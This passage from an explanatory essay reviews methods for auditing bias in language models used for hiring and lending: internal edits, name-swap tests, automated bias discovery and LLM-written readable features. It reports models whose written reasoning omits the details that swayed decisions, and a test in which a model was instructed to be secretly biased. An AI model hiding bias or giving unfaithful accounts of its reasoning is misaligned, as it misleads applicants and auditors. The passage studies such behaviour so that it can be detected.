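The edit may have done more than intended. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it, a rise of 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias. But closing a 12-point race gap by raising only White candidates' acceptance rate would lift the overall rate by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap by raising only men's would add another 6, which leaves 1.5 points unexplained.

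The experiment is still good evidence that the models used race and gender, because changing those internal values changed the decisions as predicted. It comes close to the standard that Orgad and colleagues set for claims about a model's inner parts. It also helped explain why candidates in the alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, did better than those from Georgetown or Emory. Testing from outside had not settled whether the cause was race or the colleges' prestige or location. An edit built from names alone greatly reduced the gap, so the models had probably treated the college as a sign of race.

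However, Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance, so their method tested for suspected biases and did not list the features the models used. They also explored whether a model's internals could reveal bias before it appeared in decisions. Using a technique that breaks the internal numbers into more readable components, they looked for components related to race and gender among those that most affected decisions in the simple setting. Models with more of these components seemed to become more biased once realistic details were added. Supporters of the strict requirement hope to find faults this way, before any test triggers them, but Karvonen and Marks had too few models to draw a firm conclusion. Their attempts to predict which warnings would fail gave inconsistent results.

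An employer who rents a commercial model over the internet cannot make such an edit, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. Orgad and colleagues add that prompting and further training often steer language models better than methods based on the models' inner workings. Prompting failed in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, but they did not compare the edit with further training.

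### What swapping details can establish

Researchers found both the dilemma and the bias in hiring by changing one detail and comparing the answers, which doesn't require looking inside the model. If two versions of the input differ only in the name, a consistent difference in the decisions must come from the name.

Suppose an employer runs 1,000 résumés through a model twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The model accepts 70 only under the woman's name and 30 only under the man's, so the acceptance rate is 4 percentage points higher for women. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

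The 30 decisions that went the other way may be noise, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If noise is equally common in both directions, about 60 of the 100 changed decisions are noise, and one run of the test cannot identify the roughly 40 that are not. The employer would know that the model favours women but could not tell a particular man whether he was denied an interview because of his name. Running his résumé many times under both names would give a better answer.

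Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated these swaps. One language model read 30 applications and suggested details that might matter, and the program then changed each detail in up to 2,500 applications. The researchers kept a detail if it shifted decisions and the written reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. These are some of the larger effects:

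| Task | Model | Detail in the application | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female instead of male | +5.1 points |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Ability to speak Spanish | +4.0 points |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | +6.0 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Good English | +4.8 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | +4.4 points |

Earlier researchers had looked for race and gender bias by hand. The effects of Spanish, good English and formal tone were new, so automated swaps can find some biases that investigators don't already suspect. They still miss any that the first model does not suggest. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to be secretly biased in 40 ways, the program found 34 of them.

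A model that mentions race more often is not necessarily fairer. One detail related to race appeared in GPT-4.1's reasoning in 6% of cases and in Grok 4.1 Fast's in 67.5%. When assessing loans, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues stress that Grok's underlying biases still exist. They leave users to decide whether an effect is unfair, since a bank might have a defensible reason to prefer clear English.

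A swap has to change only one thing, which is difficult. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the suggested details because the altered applications differed in other ways too. The results can also depend on how the researcher words the prompt. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which the effects of ties and of preferences for one position in the list were about as large as the demographic effects. It also reports conflicting results from India, where one study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another found no significant effect of names that signalled caste, gender or region.

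Results also go out of date as models change. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them on both race and gender, with 24,024 pairs of applications per model for race alone. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, strongly favoured White and male names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no bias on race or gender. But the models in the hiring study also looked fair until the prompt mentioned a real company. An employer therefore needs to run the swaps with its own prompt and applicants, and repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model.

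### Readable features written by a language model

An employer or lender can also have the language model answer questions about each case and leave the decision to a simpler model. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no questions to ask about each case. Claude also answered them, and a logistic regression predicted the label from the answers. The researchers then gave Claude the classification errors and told it which questions had been useful, and it replaced the weak ones. They repeated this for up to 15 rounds.

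They compared the results with those of the same language model judging each case directly. The table gives each method's average test accuracy and the number of language model calls it needs, assuming ten rounds with 500 examples.

| | Direct judgement | Readable features |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, two categories | 50.7% | 69.0% |
| Emotions in online comments, seven categories | 38.7% | 41.0% |
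| News topics, four categories | 89.7% | 81.3% |
| Calls before use | 0 | 5,010 |
| Calls per new case | 1 | 1 |

The readable version takes more resources to set up but no more to run. On news topics, it makes about 84 more errors per 1,000 articles, so readability reduces accuracy where the language model already captures the categories.

In the credit test, which gave the most striking result, half of the borrowers were at risk of default, but the direct judge marked 81% as at risk. It flagged 80–84% of the risky borrowers and 74–86% of the safe ones, so its labels were almost useless for predicting who would repay. Butler and colleagues argue that the accuracy of 50.7% could have been mistaken for a sign that the task was hard, and that the readable features exposed the fault. But anyone could have found the fault without them by counting the flags in each group, as ProPublica did with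 COMPAS. The features are more useful for building a better classifier and for showing why it refused someone.

One question is whether the borrower uses more than 40% of their available revolving credit, and another is whether they have fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts. A loan officer can check both answers against the credit report, and an applicant can dispute them. Butler and colleagues say the answers could support the reasons that American lenders must give, although somebody would first have to check for discrimination through proxies.

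The comparison favours the readable version, because it learned from about 400 labelled examples and the direct judge had none. A simple word-counting model trained on the same examples reached 62.3%, so labelled data probably explain much of the gap. The credit data were also already numeric, so a points system or an additive model could have used them without a language model, but Butler and colleagues tested neither. Each test set had only 100 cases, which is enough to distinguish 69.0% from 50.7% but not from the 65.3% reached with the first draft of the questions.

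The ten questions and their weights are visible, but a language model answers the questions, and Butler and colleagues warn that its mistakes can corrupt an otherwise transparent formula. An ordinary program could check the answers about credit data, but a résumé question such as "Does the candidate show leadership?" leaves room for judgement. The model might answer yes more readily for Tamika Williams than for Todd Baker, even though the formula doesn't include race or gender. An employer could detect this by swapping the names and comparing the ten answers, which would also show which questions the name had affected.
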